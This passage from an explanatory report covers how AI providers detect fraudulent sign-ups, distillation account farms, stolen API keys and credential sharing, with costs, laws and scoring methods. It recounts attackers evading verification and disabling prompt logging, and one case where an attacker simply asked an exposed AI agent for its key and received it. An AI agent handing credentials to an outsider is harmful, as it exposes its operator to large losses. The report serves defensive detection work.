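Here *w* is a number between 0 and 1. If fraudsters adopt a new trick, the feedback model might score a transaction at 0.9 while the delayed model, whose training data has no examples of the trick, scores it at 0.2. With *w* at 0.5, the combined score is 0.55, which may be high enough to send the case to an investigator.

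An AI provider has worse labels for training a fraud model than a bank does. A stolen card will probably lead to a chargeback eventually, but a reseller who pays with its own virtual card never causes one, and neither does a free trial. If the provider labels every account without a dispute as legitimate, it trains the fraud model to accept farmed accounts.

Labels from bans are limited in a different way, because they come in large batches from a few operators. Banning Alibaba's first pool gave Anthropic nearly 5,000 labelled accounts, but those accounts may have reflected the habits of only one supplier. Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool, which a model trained on the first might not detect.

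A provider that turns away everyone with a disposable email address never learns how many of them were honest. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this problem from simple delay. If labels arrive late for reasons unrelated to the model's decision or the label itself, the measurement of the model's performance is only out of date. If the model's decisions determine which labels arrive, the measurement is biased, and waiting doesn't fix it.

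A provider could audit its screening by admitting a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, under tight spending caps, and by reviewing a random sample of the accounts its detector passed. The hypothetical provider in the first section had a detector that flagged 288 of 10,000 accounts and missed 10 abusive ones. A random review of 500 unflagged accounts would most likely find none of those 10. If the detector had missed 110 instead, the same review would find about six. Such a review catches few abusers, but it can show that a detector is much worse than the provider believes, as long as the reviewers can recognise abuse.

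The provider can also postpone part of the decision. In the card data, more than 90% of accounts made another transaction within a day of the first fraud, so new evidence arrived well before most labels. A new API account may send its first requests within minutes. Starting it on a low spending cap and scoring it again after a day is a minor inconvenience for an honest customer.

### Free trials, credits and special programmes

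Free access attracts abuse because the operator doesn't need to recover the price of the account. In Okta's video case, the sign-up list contained several disposable email domains. The most common domain overall was qq.com, a popular Chinese email service, and Okta thinks it highly probable that people in China were getting around regional restrictions. A qq.com address alone is weak evidence of that, since Chinese speakers elsewhere use it too.

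One seller offered Okta's researchers a "created" account at the video company for $40 and claimed it would last longer than a hacked one. The seller had a history of cheating customers, so $40 may not be a real market price. The claim that it would last longer is plausible, though, because a hacked account's owner may notice and complain.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that operators most commonly set up fraudulent accounts through educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations. It had strengthened verification for all three, but didn't describe the new checks or their results.

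Start-up credit programmes are hard to protect with automatic scoring alone because the credits are so valuable. According to Okta, Anthropic gives start-ups between $25,000 and $100,000 in credits. If credits resell at 10% of face value, one successful application is worth $2,500 to $10,000, while the $100 that Amazon gives new cloud customers is worth $10. For $10,000, an operator can afford to register a real company, build a website and wait. Such an application is unlikely to involve disposable addresses or shared devices, so the provider needs a person to review it, or could release the credit in instalments as the start-up shows real use.

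Stricter checks at Anthropic also don't cover customers who sign up with a cloud platform. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that the cloud companies hold the evidence about these customers but have less at stake than the developer, because they can profit from selling whichever models are popular.

Okta, which sells passkey products, recommends that AI providers require a passkey at sign-up. A passkey is a cryptographic login held by the user's device or password manager, which replaces the password. Okta hasn't yet observed passkeys in any sign-up fraud campaign it tracks, but that may only be because few of the targeted services require them. A passkey makes automated registration harder, but it doesn't verify who the user is, and Okta accepts that it won't stop a determined person from creating an account.

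### Identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

Identity verification deals with this directly by asking for something that most people have only a few of. OpenAI introduced it for API customers in April 2025, allowing organisations to verify themselves to unlock advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says the company may now ask for business verification, identity verification or both, depending on the product.

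For a business, OpenAI may compare the legal name, address and registration or tax number with official records, examine documents, and screen for compliance risks. For a person, it requires an original government photo ID from a supported country and sometimes a selfie, which must match the photo on the ID. Each person may verify only one account or organisation. This limit works like a velocity rule with no time limit, so an operator who wants 300 verified accounts needs 300 people or 300 convincing forgeries. A customer who fails keeps their existing access, so the check protects only the newer or more sensitive products.

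Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar procedure, run by the company Persona. Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. Someone verifying an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number as well as their own ID. In June 2026, two months after the checks began, PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to ask some users for identification. Anthropic also demands verification from accounts it already suspects of resale, and bans those that fail.

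Both checks connect an account with a person at one moment. They don't establish who uses the API key a week later.

### What verification costs an operator

In describing its checks, neither company says how many people fail, how many of those were abusive, or whether abuse fell afterwards. The campaigns in Anthropic's September report give only indirect evidence. Alibaba's accounts sent over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, after the checks had begun, so the early rollout didn't stop large-scale farming. But Anthropic was checking only some users, and these accounts may never have been asked to complete a check.

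Operators can also get past verification by buying forgeries or paying recruits, as Qian described. If each recruit cost $30, roughly the most she said a black-market iris scan would cost, verifying the approximately 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba would have cost about $750,000. Spread over 28.8 million exchanges, that is about 2.6 cents per exchange.

CNAS quotes an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges disclosed in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, one exchange would cost 5 to 12 cents. Verification, at 2.6 cents per exchange, would add roughly a fifth to a half to that cost, which a well-funded lab could afford. A reseller who earns $10 from a trial credit would lose money by paying $30 for verification.

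The calculation also assumes that each account is verified once. An operator has to pay again to replace each account it loses, so identity checks are more effective when the provider quickly finds the bad accounts that passed them. If providers or researchers tracked the prices of verified and unverified accounts, the difference would be a fairly direct measure of how much the checks add to operators' costs. An increase in that difference would mean that the checks were getting harder to pass.

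### Objections to identity checks

TechRadar reported in April 2026 that some Claude users worried about the company storing their documents and using them for other purposes. Anthropic says on its help page that Persona holds the images, that Anthropic looks at them when it needs to (to review an appeal, for example), and that neither the ID nor the selfie is used to train models. Anthropic must still hand over data in response to valid legal demands. Users also have to trust a company they didn't choose with a copy of their passport, which they can't change as easily as a password if it leaks.

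Identity checks could send some honest people to the grey market, where many sellers ask for no personal information. A developer who refuses to show Anthropic a passport may instead buy access from a relay that can read every prompt.

Other people are willing to verify their identity but lack the right document. Both companies reject expired IDs, temporary paper documents and digital driving licences. OpenAI accepts residence permits and employment authorisation cards, which should help some migrants, but the ID must come from a country on its list. Business checks are awkward for informal research groups and open-source projects, which may have no registration number.

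Technical failures exclude people too. In *Organization could not be verified*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer who had paid $200 described trying a passport, a driving licence and a national ID card without success, and receiving messages that the session had expired. One forum post can't show how common such failures are. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a verification result, while Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers a form for contacting its staff. An OpenAI customer whose upload fails loses access to new products, but a suspected Anthropic customer could lose the account.

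### Know-your-customer law

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to establish who their customers are before opening accounts. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for companies that rent out computing infrastructure. According to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024), the rule would require these companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes, and would cover free trials.

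The proposal has stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as not enacted in March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, from a company that sells identity checks, described it as unfinished in 2026, with a one-year grace period expected once it became final. Even then, the rule might not cover most API sales. It applies to services on which customers can run software "that is not predefined", and a customer who only sends prompts to a finished model arguably isn't running such software.

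A newer rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China and certain other countries. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that US export controls did not previously bar data centres from giving such customers remote access. Data centre operators now have a strong reason to find out who owns their large customers. But the rule has a high threshold and gives a provider little help with a false account that buys a few dollars' worth of answers.

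Congress has focused on the people who sell accounts. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in April 2026, and its text reappeared in June in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign entity that knowingly supplies accounts to users whom a model's owner excludes because of their location. The definition exempts services that only disguise users' locations to give them internet access for free expression. Providers could face sanctions and export restrictions. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill's aim but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

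State laws focus on other issues. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California is also extending age checks to AI chatbots (McConvey, *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*, 2026), but a provider can confirm that a user is an adult without identifying them.

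The least punitive part of the federal bill may be the most useful for detection. It would have the Commerce Department assess the strengths and weaknesses of detection methods within 180 days, publish best practices a month later, and set up a confidential channel for model owners to voluntarily report account networks. Card processors can already see one stolen card being used at thousands of shops, but AI providers mostly see only their own sign-ups, so an operator refused by one can try the same phone number and card at the next.

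## How can a provider tell that an honest customer's key has been stolen?

Sign-up checks don't stop a thief who takes over an honest customer's existing account. The account has already passed those checks, its payment card is valid, and it may have years of ordinary use behind it. The provider can compare today's requests with those the same customer sent last month, whereas it can only compare a new applicant with other people. It can also ask the customer, who has good reason to answer because the thief is running up their bill.

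### Where keys leak

Programmers often write a key directly into their code and then publish the code. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites the security company GitGuardian, which found 23.8 million passwords, keys and other secrets in public GitHub contributions from 2024, 25% more than the year before. About 4.6% of the 69.6 million repositories it scanned contained at least one secret. The count covers secrets of every type, so it doesn't show how many were AI keys.

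Mobile apps leak access too, because the owner of a phone can read what its apps send. In *Mind your key* (2026), Gao, Wang and colleagues tested 444 free iPhone apps with AI features. They sent a test prompt from each app, captured the request by routing the phone's traffic through a computer that decrypted it, and replayed the request with different text. The replay worked for 282 apps (64%). Of these, 54 sent a provider's API key in plain text, and 42 of those keys were OpenAI's. Another 136 sent a token, usually one issued by the developer's server, and 92 relied on a server that required no credential. *LM-Scout* (2025) found that 127 of 181 Android apps did not properly protect their access to a model.

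In 222 of the 282 leaking iPhone apps, requests went from the phone to the AI provider through a server run for the developer. Someone who abuses one of these apps never holds the provider's key. Their requests reach the provider from the developer's usual server and software, so most of the signals described below would look normal, apart from the volume of requests.

Keys and tokens also leak from computers infected with infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords, browser session tokens and configuration files. Okta analysed a free sample that criminals posted on Telegram on 2 August 2026, with data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. It found 561 Anthropic session tokens on 404 of the machines (about 7%), and 164 of those tokens had not yet expired. Okta concludes that most of the machines held AI-related tokens, but this is true only if general Google sign-in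 tokens, which also open Gmail, are counted. The sample contained only 24 working API keys, for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. Infostealers may therefore be a bigger problem for subscriptions than for API accounts, although Okta didn't test whether the unexpired session tokens would have given a thief access.

Attackers can also steal keys from other companies that customers entrust them to. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* describes a November 2026 case in which attackers used a previously unknown flaw in Railway's systems to steal its customers' AI keys and cloud credentials, then ran up about $740,000 in charges. In May, Braintrust, which also stored customers' AI keys, told all its customers to replace them after a break-in, although it had confirmed only one affected customer, according to Secure Blink. After a breach like this,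 the AI provider might see odd behaviour from many unrelated customers on the same day. If it finds that they all use one supplier, it can warn the supplier's other customers before the thief uses their keys.

### From one break-in to a market

The cloud security company Sysdig documented the first case in May 2024 and called it "LLMjacking" (an LLM is a large language model). *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes attackers who broke into a server running outdated web software, copied its cloud credentials and tried to use them to reach Claude. Their script could test credentials for ten AI services. It also referred to an open-source program that puts many accounts behind one address, which suggested the attackers meant to sell access.

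Brucato estimated what such a thief could cost a victim in the worst case. Amazon's cloud allowed 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens for Claude 2, and the estimate assumed four regions:

500 thousand tokens × $0.016 × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

This is the maximum the quota allows, and nobody had received such a bill. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day for a thief using the more expensive Claude 3 Opus.

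Victims have since lost that much. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on thefts investigated by Mandiant, its incident-response business. Its main figures, quoted in Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026), are charges above $100,000 in a single day and totals as high as $1 million before the victims cut off access.

The early thieves and their customers often wanted fairly ordinary things. Where victims had switched on prompt logging, Sysdig found that about 95% of what the attackers sent was role-play. One user was apparently a student working on a university project about chatbots in Russia, where sanctions had cut off normal access. Stolen keys also power an automated hacking tool sold on criminal forums, according to a finding by the security firm Bitsight reported in Pogorelec (2026), *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*.

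By early 2026 the trade had become more organised. Morin's Sysdig article *LLMjacking* (2026), which has the same title as Brucato's, describes an operation that other researchers had named Bizarre Bazaar. Its operators scanned the internet for poorly protected AI servers, tested what each could do, and sold access through Telegram and Discord. Morin doesn't say how many victims or buyers there were.

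Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, describes another service, from Mandiant's investigations, that sold unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left one victim with almost $1 million in costs. The service would have needed more than 16,000 monthly payments to match that loss, so it probably earned far less than the damage it did.

Okta lists three recent losses: nearly $1 million at one organisation, a $25,000 bill for a software architect, and $600,000 in credits at an organisation that tests AI models. The last was METR, a research nonprofit.

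Microsoft took one group of sellers to court. In late July 2024, it discovered that outsiders were using customers' Azure OpenAI Service keys to generate illicit content, and it traced the keys to public websites. It sued ten people that December, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. A court order then let Microsoft seize a website connected to the group, which it calls Storm-2139. The Record reports that some members blamed one another after the seizure, and Microsoft said the disruption helped it investigate further. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The company was also preparing criminal referrals. A lawsuit may deter sellers, but Microsoft filed this one about five months after the discovery, and a thief can run up huge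 charges on a customer's key in a day.

### Signs that someone else is using the key

Thieves usually test a key before using or selling it. In Brucato's case, the attackers deliberately sent an invalid request because the type of error would show whether the credential could reach the model. Brucato's detection rule looks for that error. An honest programmer can also trigger it while debugging, so one failed call from one customer is weak evidence of theft.

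The provider, however, can compare activity across customers, which no single customer can do. If one network address tries keys belonging to fifty unrelated customers within an hour, a thief is probably testing a batch of stolen keys. A model router whose customers bring their own keys would look similar, but there are few large routers and a provider can learn to recognise them.

When use of a key rises, the provider can check whether the requests come from a new network or country. A company's servers normally use a small set of addresses, so an unfamiliar country stands out. But honest customers also change hosting companies or open foreign offices, and thieves can hide behind proxies. Okta warns that proxies can defeat checks for "impossible travel", such as a login from Paris an hour after one from Tokyo.

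An unfamiliar client program is also useful evidence of theft. In Sysdig's first case, some requests carried the name of an open-source program that the attackers' script also mentioned. A customer who has used one software library for a year is unlikely to switch to that program overnight. But the sender chooses what name to report, so a familiar name is only weak evidence that a request is honest. Schneier (2025), in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, quotes a description of Microsoft's complaint, which alleged that the defendants designed their requests to resemble legitimate ones.

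A sudden change of model is another sign. Thieves don't pay for what they use, so they have no reason to choose a cheap model. They also keep up with new releases. Morin notes that attackers added DeepSeek-V3 to their targets within days of its release. Sysdig saw attackers use stolen cloud credentials to switch on models that the customer had never enabled, and some turned off the customer's prompt logging. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had never activated the AI services. Such an account has no past AI use to compare with, but the first activation is itself a sign. Mandiant and Google advise companies to treat any unauthorised activation as a critical security incident. The cloud provider still has to ask the customer whether the activation was authorised, because honest customers also activate models for the first time.

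Volume is the easiest signal to see, but it is also the easiest to misread when the customer sends many requests. The attackers Sysdig watched sent hundreds of requests a day for months, then 61,000 in three hours on 11 July 2024. Almost any monitoring would catch that spike, but the earlier hundreds a day would go unnoticed in the traffic of a company that sends 50,000. If the provider keeps updating its profile of the customer, it will also gradually learn to treat the thief's requests as normal.

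Use of a key at unusual hours adds some evidence of theft, such as when a team that has only ever worked office hours becomes active at three in the morning. This signal is becoming less useful as more customers run automated agents overnight.

### One day scored against the customer's past

A provider can score a change in volume, as a theft in February 2026 shows. Someone obtained a Google Cloud key belonging to three developers in Mexico and used it for Gemini's text and image models. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that the team normally spent about $180 a month and was billed $82,314 after roughly two days. Google had not reduced the bill at the time of the report.

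The team's normal spending works out at $6 a day. Suppose that on about two thirds of days it spends between half and twice that amount, $3 to $12. The provider can then measure how unusual a day is by counting how many times the $6 must double to reach that day's spending:

score = log₂(today's spending ÷ usual daily spending)

A $6 day scores 0 and a $12 day scores 1. The theft averaged $41,157 a day, which scores 12.7. (For a customer whose spending varies more, the provider would divide the score by that customer's usual spread.)

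An alarm set at a score of 3 would go off when spending reaches $48. At its average pace, the theft would have passed $48 in under two minutes. The alarm has to run on live token counts, because a daily report would arrive after most of the damage was done.

If daily scores follow a bell curve, an alarm set at a score of 3 would go off for an honest customer about once in 740 days. A provider with 100,000 such customers would therefore get about 135 false alarms a day. The real number would probably be higher, because honest customers' usage tends to jump when something goes well.

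A product launch is the obvious example, so the table compares the theft with an imagined day when the same team releases a popular feature. The spending figures for the ordinary day and the theft come from the real case, and the other details are invented.

| | Ordinary day | Theft | Product launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending | $6 | $41,157 | $1,500 |
| Volume score | 0 | 12.7 | 8.0 |
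| Model | Cheap text model | Expensive image model, new to the account | Expensive image model, new to the account |
| Network | One server in Mexico | Servers abroad | The old server and new ones abroad |
| Client program | The team's usual library | A different library | A newer library |
| Hours | Working day | All hours | All hours |
| Failed calls | Few | A burst just before heavy use | Many during the previous week |

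Both days are far above the threshold, and nearly everything else about them looks new too. Raising the threshold to 9 would keep this launch from setting off the alarm, but the thief could then spend about $3,000 a day without setting it off either.

The account's other records might help distinguish a product launch from a theft. Before a launch, somebody usually signs in, creates a key for the new product and perhaps asks for a higher limit. After a theft, the old traffic often continues unchanged while a separate stream begins on the same key. Neither pattern is reliable, since a busy team may reuse an old key for a new product and forget to tell anyone.

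The provider can settle the question by asking the customer. It should use an email address or phone number it already had on file, because a thief with a stolen session token may be able to read messages inside the account. If charges grew as fast as in the Mexican theft, a twelve-hour wait for a reply would cost about $20,000, so the provider also needs a way to limit spending in the meantime (a later section compares the options).

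A customer's past usage is least useful when it is very large and erratic. METR (2026) describes how an attacker stole one of its keys in March. A researcher had put AI agents on a personal server, and a flaw in the server's software silently turned off the login page. The attacker asked an agent for its key, then used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks, or nearly $29,000 a day.

METR missed the theft for so long because it often runs very large tests and was used to seeing spurious error messages in its work with unreleased models. An AI company had given it the credits for free, so METR received no bill, and the key could not have a spending limit. METR says its own staff realised that the extra usage wasn't part of a test and then alerted the AI company. The increase of nearly $29,000 a day may have been modest for the whole organisation but huge for a single researcher's project.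 A provider that keeps a separate history for each key is more likely to notice such a theft, as long as customers give each project its own key.

### Finding leaked keys before thieves do

A provider can sometimes find a leaked key without waiting for unusual activity. Many AI keys begin with a recognisable string of characters, so a program can search text for them. The program can then confirm that a key works by making a harmless request, such as listing the models the key can use. Okta found the 24 working keys with TruffleHog, an open-source scanner. The company that issued a key can skip the test request because it can look up the key and its owner in its own records.

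GitHub runs such a search on public code. Companies register the formats of their keys, and GitHub sends them any matches so that they can revoke the key or warn the customer. This method raises very few false alarms, because a working key on a public page has leaked, whoever is using it. But a search of public code won't find keys in an app's network traffic, a supplier's database or an infostealer's files. A provider could collect the infostealer files that criminals post and search them for keys in the same way.

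Thieves move quickly. Morin says that attackers will test anything exposed to the internet, "often within hours", though she gives no measurements. In one of Mandiant's cases, attackers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, an average of more than 17 a second.

Owners are much slower. Gao and colleagues warned the developers of all 282 leaking iPhone apps and tried the captured requests again after 90 days. For 78 apps (28%) the server now refused the request, and for 66 (23%) it still worked. The rest had mostly gone offline or returned other errors. (The abstract describes 72% as still exploitable, but that includes every app without a confirmed fix.)

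The 28% overstates how many developers acted. In 51 of the 78 apps, the server rejected the captured token because it had expired, which would have happened without any warning, and an attacker might be able to capture a fresh token from the same app. Developers had clearly acted in the other 27 apps, 15 by revoking a plain-text key and 12 by adding a login to an open server. Expiry was also unreliable, since 30 apps still accepted the old token after 90 days and one token was valid for 100 years.

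Developers may hesitate to revoke a key because doing so can break every installed copy of an app until its users update it. According to the University of Vienna, a study of 10,331 Android and iPhone apps by Schmidt, Schrittwieser and Weippl found that developers often removed a secret from later versions but forgot to revoke it, so anyone with an old copy could still use the secret.

Gao and colleagues wrote to the apps' developers. OpenAI could have revoked the 42 leaked OpenAI keys within a day if it had received the list, but the apps' honest users would have lost service without warning. If nobody has abused a key yet, the provider can give the key's owner a few days to replace it and monitor it closely until then. Once abuse starts, waiting could harm the owner more than an outage would.

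## How can a provider tell that one credential serves many people?

A customer whose credential is stolen usually helps the provider, but one who lends or sells access has a reason to deny it. The provider therefore has to work out from its own records how many people use one credential. Streaming companies and software sellers have faced similar problems for years.

### How Netflix detects sharing outside the home

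Netflix lets the people in one home share an account, so it needs to know where the viewers are more than how many there are. Netflix defines a household as the devices connected to the internet at the main place where the subscriber watches. People outside the household need their own account, or the subscriber can pay to add them as extra members.

A subscriber sets the household from a television, and any device that uses the account on the same internet connection then joins it. If the subscriber doesn't do this, Netflix sets the household itself from IP addresses, device identifiers and account activity. The company says it doesn't collect GPS data, but it does collect identifiers from network equipment such as routers, according to an excerpt from its privacy statement that ConductAtlas published. HBO and Disney+ now run household checks too, as Loynds (2026) explains in *Why Do Streaming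 Services Make You Update Your Household?*

Honest subscribers also watch away from home. Netflix tells people with a second home to open the app and play something for a few seconds at their main home once a month, and again each time they arrive at the second. If it blocks a television in a hotel, the guest can request a code, which goes to the account owner's email or phone and expires after 15 minutes. After several wrong codes, Netflix blocks the device for 24 hours. A code shows only that the viewer can reach the owner. When Netflix was testing such codes, Zhang and Challis (2021) pointed out in *Towards addressing unauthorized sharing of subscriptions* that the codes won't stop sharing if the owner is happy to pass them on.

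The monthly visit is awkward for some honest customers. In a reader comment on the consumer site Techlicious, a couple with homes in Ohio and Georgia said they stay in one home for a couple of months at a time. They can't connect from the other home during that time, so they would have to keep changing their household from the television.

Netflix had estimated that sharing involved more than 100 million households, according to Axios' *Netflix's password-sharing crackdown yields dividends* (2023). Fortune (2023) reports that Netflix lost a million users in three months in Spain, where it enforced its sharing rules early. It still extended the rules to more than 100 countries in May 2023. Netflix's *FINAL Q2 23 Shareholder Letter* (2023) reports that it gained 5.9 million paying subscribers that quarter, with more sign-ups than cancellations and higher revenue in every region.

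An outside measurement supports the claim about sign-ups but also shows that many people left. Brady's *A First Look At The Impact of Netflix's Password Sharing Crackdown* reports that average daily sign-ups in the United States were 102% higher than in the previous 60 days, and that the ratio of sign-ups to cancellations rose 25.6%. Together, these figures imply that cancellations rose by about 60%. It is hard to say how much of either change the household rule caused, because Netflix had also introduced a cheaper plan with advertising and, as AdExchanger noted, departing customers couldn't choose the sharing rules as their reason for cancelling. The figures also don't show how many honest households Netflix blocked by mistake.

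### Scoring devices and locations

Zhang and Challis of Adobe developed a similar method for pay-television companies. They analysed three months of logs from 30.6 million accounts, including GPS coordinates, and identified each account's base, the location where it was used most. A device that never appears at the base raises the account's score, especially if someone uses it more than 50 miles from there. A device that appears both at the base and in many other places adds very little, so frequent travellers usually score low. One account with two devices and a long list of locations around New York scored 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

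The number of devices matters much less. Among accounts used in only one place, one with 27 devices scored 0.05 and one with 72 scored 0.21. Even 400 devices in one place would score 0.46, slightly below the researchers' threshold of 0.5. They were lenient because large families own many devices, and because they thought few people were faking their location. At that threshold they flagged 6.45% of accounts, nearly two million. The most extreme had 33,909 devices in three months, which is surely resale or theft. But the researchers had no confirmed cases to test against and checked individual accounts instead, so the false-positive rate is unknown.

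In *Detecting Illegal Credential Sharing in Video Subscription*, a paper from the network company Cisco, Ovadia-Amsalem and Blatt counted households more directly. For each of 1.3 million accounts, they drew a graph linking each device to the places where it was used. Devices and places connected by any chain of links form one household. If a student uses a laptop at home and in a university room, the laptop joins the two places. A stranger's television in another city has no link to either, so it forms a second household.

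Links also fade, so that one visit to a friend doesn't join two homes forever:

new weight = recent viewings + old weight × γ^(time passed)

Here γ is below 1. If γ were 0.5 per month, eight viewings at a friend's flat would count as one after three months, and the method could eventually drop the link. Households that join now and then suggest a family with a child at university, while a steep rise in unconnected households suggests that someone is selling the account. Experts supplied these rules, and the researchers reviewed their results with the streaming provider but didn't publish error rates.

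### Separating people by their behaviour

Neither method works well if everyone connects from the same place. Another approach is to look for several people's habits in one account's history.

Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues (2012), in *Guess Who Rated This Movie*, tried this with nothing but film ratings. They assumed that a person's rating of a film depends on how well its features match that person's tastes:

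rating = tastes × features + usual generosity + noise

(The tastes and features are lists of numbers, which the model multiplies pair by pair and adds up.) One set of tastes should fit a single person's ratings fairly well. If two people with different tastes share the account, two sets will fit much better. Two sets always fit at least slightly better, though, so the researchers flagged an account only if the improvement exceeded an allowance:

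error with one person − error with two people > τ × log(*m*) ÷ *m*

where *m* is the number of ratings and τ sets how cautious the test is.

They tested it on two datasets. The first contained 272 accounts, each made by merging the ratings of two people who lived together, along with the 544 individuals. The second contained 300 pairs of randomly chosen Netflix users and the 600 individuals. They measured how often the test ranked a random shared account above a random single-user one, where guessing would score 0.5. The test scored 0.77 on the real households and 0.98 on the Netflix pairs.

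The lower figure is probably the better guide. Random strangers have less in common than people who live together, and every Netflix user in the test had rated at least 500 films. The 600 individuals also came from accounts that the paper's own method had already classified as having one user, which made the second test easier.

Even a score of 0.77 can leave many false positives. At one setting, the test caught about 70% of the shared accounts, but about 40% of the accounts it flagged had a single user. On the household data, where a third of accounts were shared, that implies a false-positive rate of about 23%. If only 5% of accounts were shared, the same test would flag more than six single-user accounts for each shared one.

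The choice of threshold also changes the results. When the researchers applied their method to 54,390 real Netflix accounts, one standard rule classified 17,558 as shared and a more cautious rule classified 4,072, and nobody knows which count was closer to the truth.

*Identifying Users behind Shared Accounts in Online Streaming Services* (2018) describes a method for separating the listeners who share a music streaming account. The method turns each listening session into a list of numbers based on its songs, artists and albums, then groups similar sessions and treats each group as one person. Jiang, Li and colleagues tested it on 370 artificial accounts, each containing the histories of one to four Last.fm users, and on 88,399 real accounts from the music service KKBOX.

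The researchers scored how closely the groups matched the real users, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). On the KKBOX accounts, the method scored 0.43 when they told it how many users each account had and 0.24 when it had to estimate the number. On the artificial accounts, it scored 0.61 and 0.34. A second measure, which combines precision with the share of sessions found, fell much less on KKBOX, from 0.68 to 0.63. A provider looking for sharing doesn't know the number of users in advance, so the lower scores are the relevant ones.

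The KKBOX scores also depend on the doubtful assumption that each device represents a separate person, which gave an average of almost four "users" per account. Someone who listens to jazz on a phone and pop on a laptop would count as two people, and a couple who share a tablet would count as one.

In both studies the method did better on combinations of strangers than on real accounts. This suggests it may be better at detecting resale, where the buyers are strangers to one another, than at detecting a couple who share a login. Zhang and Challis add that finding several people on an account doesn't help a streaming company much, because most of them may live together. In the survey in *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!* (2026), about 95% of participants shared their streaming accounts.

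### How software sellers count users

Business software sellers usually count either people or simultaneous uses. A named-user licence, often called a seat, is for one particular person, so a company with 100 users buys 100 seats. A floating licence limits how many people can use the program at once, so the seller doesn't need to know how many users there are in total. If a company buys 20 floating licences, a licence server admits the first 20 users and makes the next one wait.

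Many contracts also let the seller audit the customer's use. Disputes arise when people use one program through another, as happened between the software company SAP and the drinks company Diageo. Diageo's customers placed orders through a system it had built, which exchanged data with its SAP software. SAP argued that all 5,800 customers needed named-user licences. It claimed £54.5 million in fees, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court rules for SAP against Diageo in indirect licensing case*.

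In February 2017, the High Court in London ruled that these customers used SAP's software indirectly. The contract defined a named user as someone authorised to access the software "directly or indirectly" (Sookman, 2017). Diageo argued that its separate payment for the SAP program connecting the two systems covered this access, but the judge disagreed. However, the court refused to put all the users in one of the most expensive categories and left the amount to be decided at a later trial (Hunton & Williams, 2017). It also refused to let SAP inspect Diageo's systems because Diageo had already supplied the usage information that the contract required (RPC, *Software licensing*).

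The main dispute was about who counted as a user, which traffic records alone couldn't settle. Flexera, a licensing company, advises sellers to ask whether their customers could unknowingly break the terms. An AI provider should ask the same about an agency that shares one subscription among several employees and considers it the company's account.

### Which signals carry over to AI models

Simultaneous sessions are weak evidence that several people are sharing a credential. In July 2025 Anthropic emailed subscribers to announce weekly limits, which it expected to affect fewer than 5% of them. In the email, published by Stark Insider (2025), the company blamed the strain on capacity on account sharing and resale, but also on subscribers who ran Claude "24/7 in the background". A weekly limit, like a floating licence, caps use without identifying the users.

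VentureBeat reported that most subscribers on Anthropic's largest personal plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week with the Sonnet 4 model. A week has 168 hours, so using all of that allowance would take roughly one and a half to three sessions running nonstop. A provider that sells such a plan to individuals can't treat parallel sessions as proof of sharing.

Round-the-clock activity is also weak evidence of sharing, because one person's agents can run at all hours. Typed messages are more informative. If they arrive at every hour of the day for weeks, more than one person is probably typing them. A provider can often distinguish typed messages from automated requests in its own app, but this is much harder with requests that arrive through an API.

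Use from distant locations is better evidence of sharing if the provider also considers what connects those locations. A developer may work on a laptop in Lisbon while agents run on a rented server in Virginia. These would appear as two households in the Cisco graph because the laptop and server are never in the same place. An AI provider could add projects to the graph, which would link the two machines if they work on the same code. Ten unrelated buyers would probably have neither a place nor a project in common.

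Counting devices helps detect shared subscriptions, because people sign in through a browser or app that can carry a device identifier. API requests usually lack one. The client program's name is a poor substitute, since one person may use several programs and many people may use the same one.

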